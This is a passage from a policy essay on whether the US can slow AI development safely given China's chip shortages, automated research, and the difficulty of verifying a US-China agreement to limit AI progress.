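China's access to chips threatens the US lead more slowly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which describes the rule, estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title look high. By the 3.25-month rule,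 losing that third would set China back about two months. Even that would offset more than half of the lead the US would lose by halving its own compute.

That assumes the government enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts. Chinese companies could also get around it. According to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China's largest technology companies are believed to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, more are said to be waiting in Hong Kong, and middlemen might rent computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. For now the restrictions seem to be hurting Chinese companies. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reported that Tencent's president told analysts the restrictions would slow the training of its models, and that a Shanghai investor described them to AFP as a "total lockdown" in the short term.

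China may eventually make its own replacements for the chips it can't buy. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. But the memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of its output of HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Problems like this take years to solve, so they protect the American lead during a slowdown of some months but not during one that lasts into the 2030s. If the US is going to slow down, it can do so more safely while China is still short of chips.

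Automated research is the strongest reason to doubt ChinaTalk's conclusion. Suppose American companies agree not to use AI to speed up their research, and a Chinese company does not. If automation doubled the Chinese company's rate of progress, it would close a seven-month gap in seven months, even with the Americans improving as fast as before. The 13-month limit would no longer hold either, because a company that copied a model could use it to help build a better one.

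A Chinese company would first need models good enough to automate research. Amodei dates the American speed-up to roughly the summer of 2026, so a seven-month lag would put China's in early 2027. The company would also need chips to run the models and test their ideas, and it has far fewer than its American competitors. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much automated research a shortage of chips prevents. Until somebody does, limits on automated research are riskier for the US than limits on compute, although automated research is what worries Amodei most.

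### What an agreement with China would change

If only the US slows down, a seven-month lead lets it delay by seven months before China catches up, or somewhat more if China depends on American models. If China agreed to slow down by half as much, the US could delay by 14 months. If China slowed down by as much as the US, the lead would not shrink, so it would not limit how long the US could delay.

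Beijing has shown no interest in such a bargain. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state-owned China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a telecoms expert who said that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI's risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

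Amodei's plan makes that hard to avoid, since he wants China to cooperate on safety while the US restricts Chinese access to chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares his plan with a game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the preprint's four scenarios, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. The follower stops sprinting because it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not because it has fewer chips. If the preprint is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might make an agreement more likely than another chip rule would.

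The two governments have made a small start on this. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI, due to begin in November. Andrew Polk, Trivium's co-founder, said soon after the visit that it was unclear what the dialogue would involve. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trivium has doubts about how the hotline would work in a crisis, because China's behaviour over COVID-19 suggests that it would sooner cut off communication than share what had happened.

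IFP recommends that the US use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, expect less from diplomacy. They interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that there won't be a treaty on the current course. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris said that a treaty would have to get through the Senate, and that only a deadly accident would bring Trump and Xi to a deal. Even then, he said, the US doesn't yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

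How much verification matters depends on what the two sides promise. Amodei lists four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count self-improvement like missiles, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It prefers the model of the 1963 test ban, which covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance.

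By that standard, the US and China could begin with promises that each can check from outside. Satellites can find large data centres, so a cap on their number or size is more realistic than a cap on what happens in them. Each country can also test whether the other's public models help with, for example, biological weapons. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would need inspectors inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposes for American companies. Neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors in.
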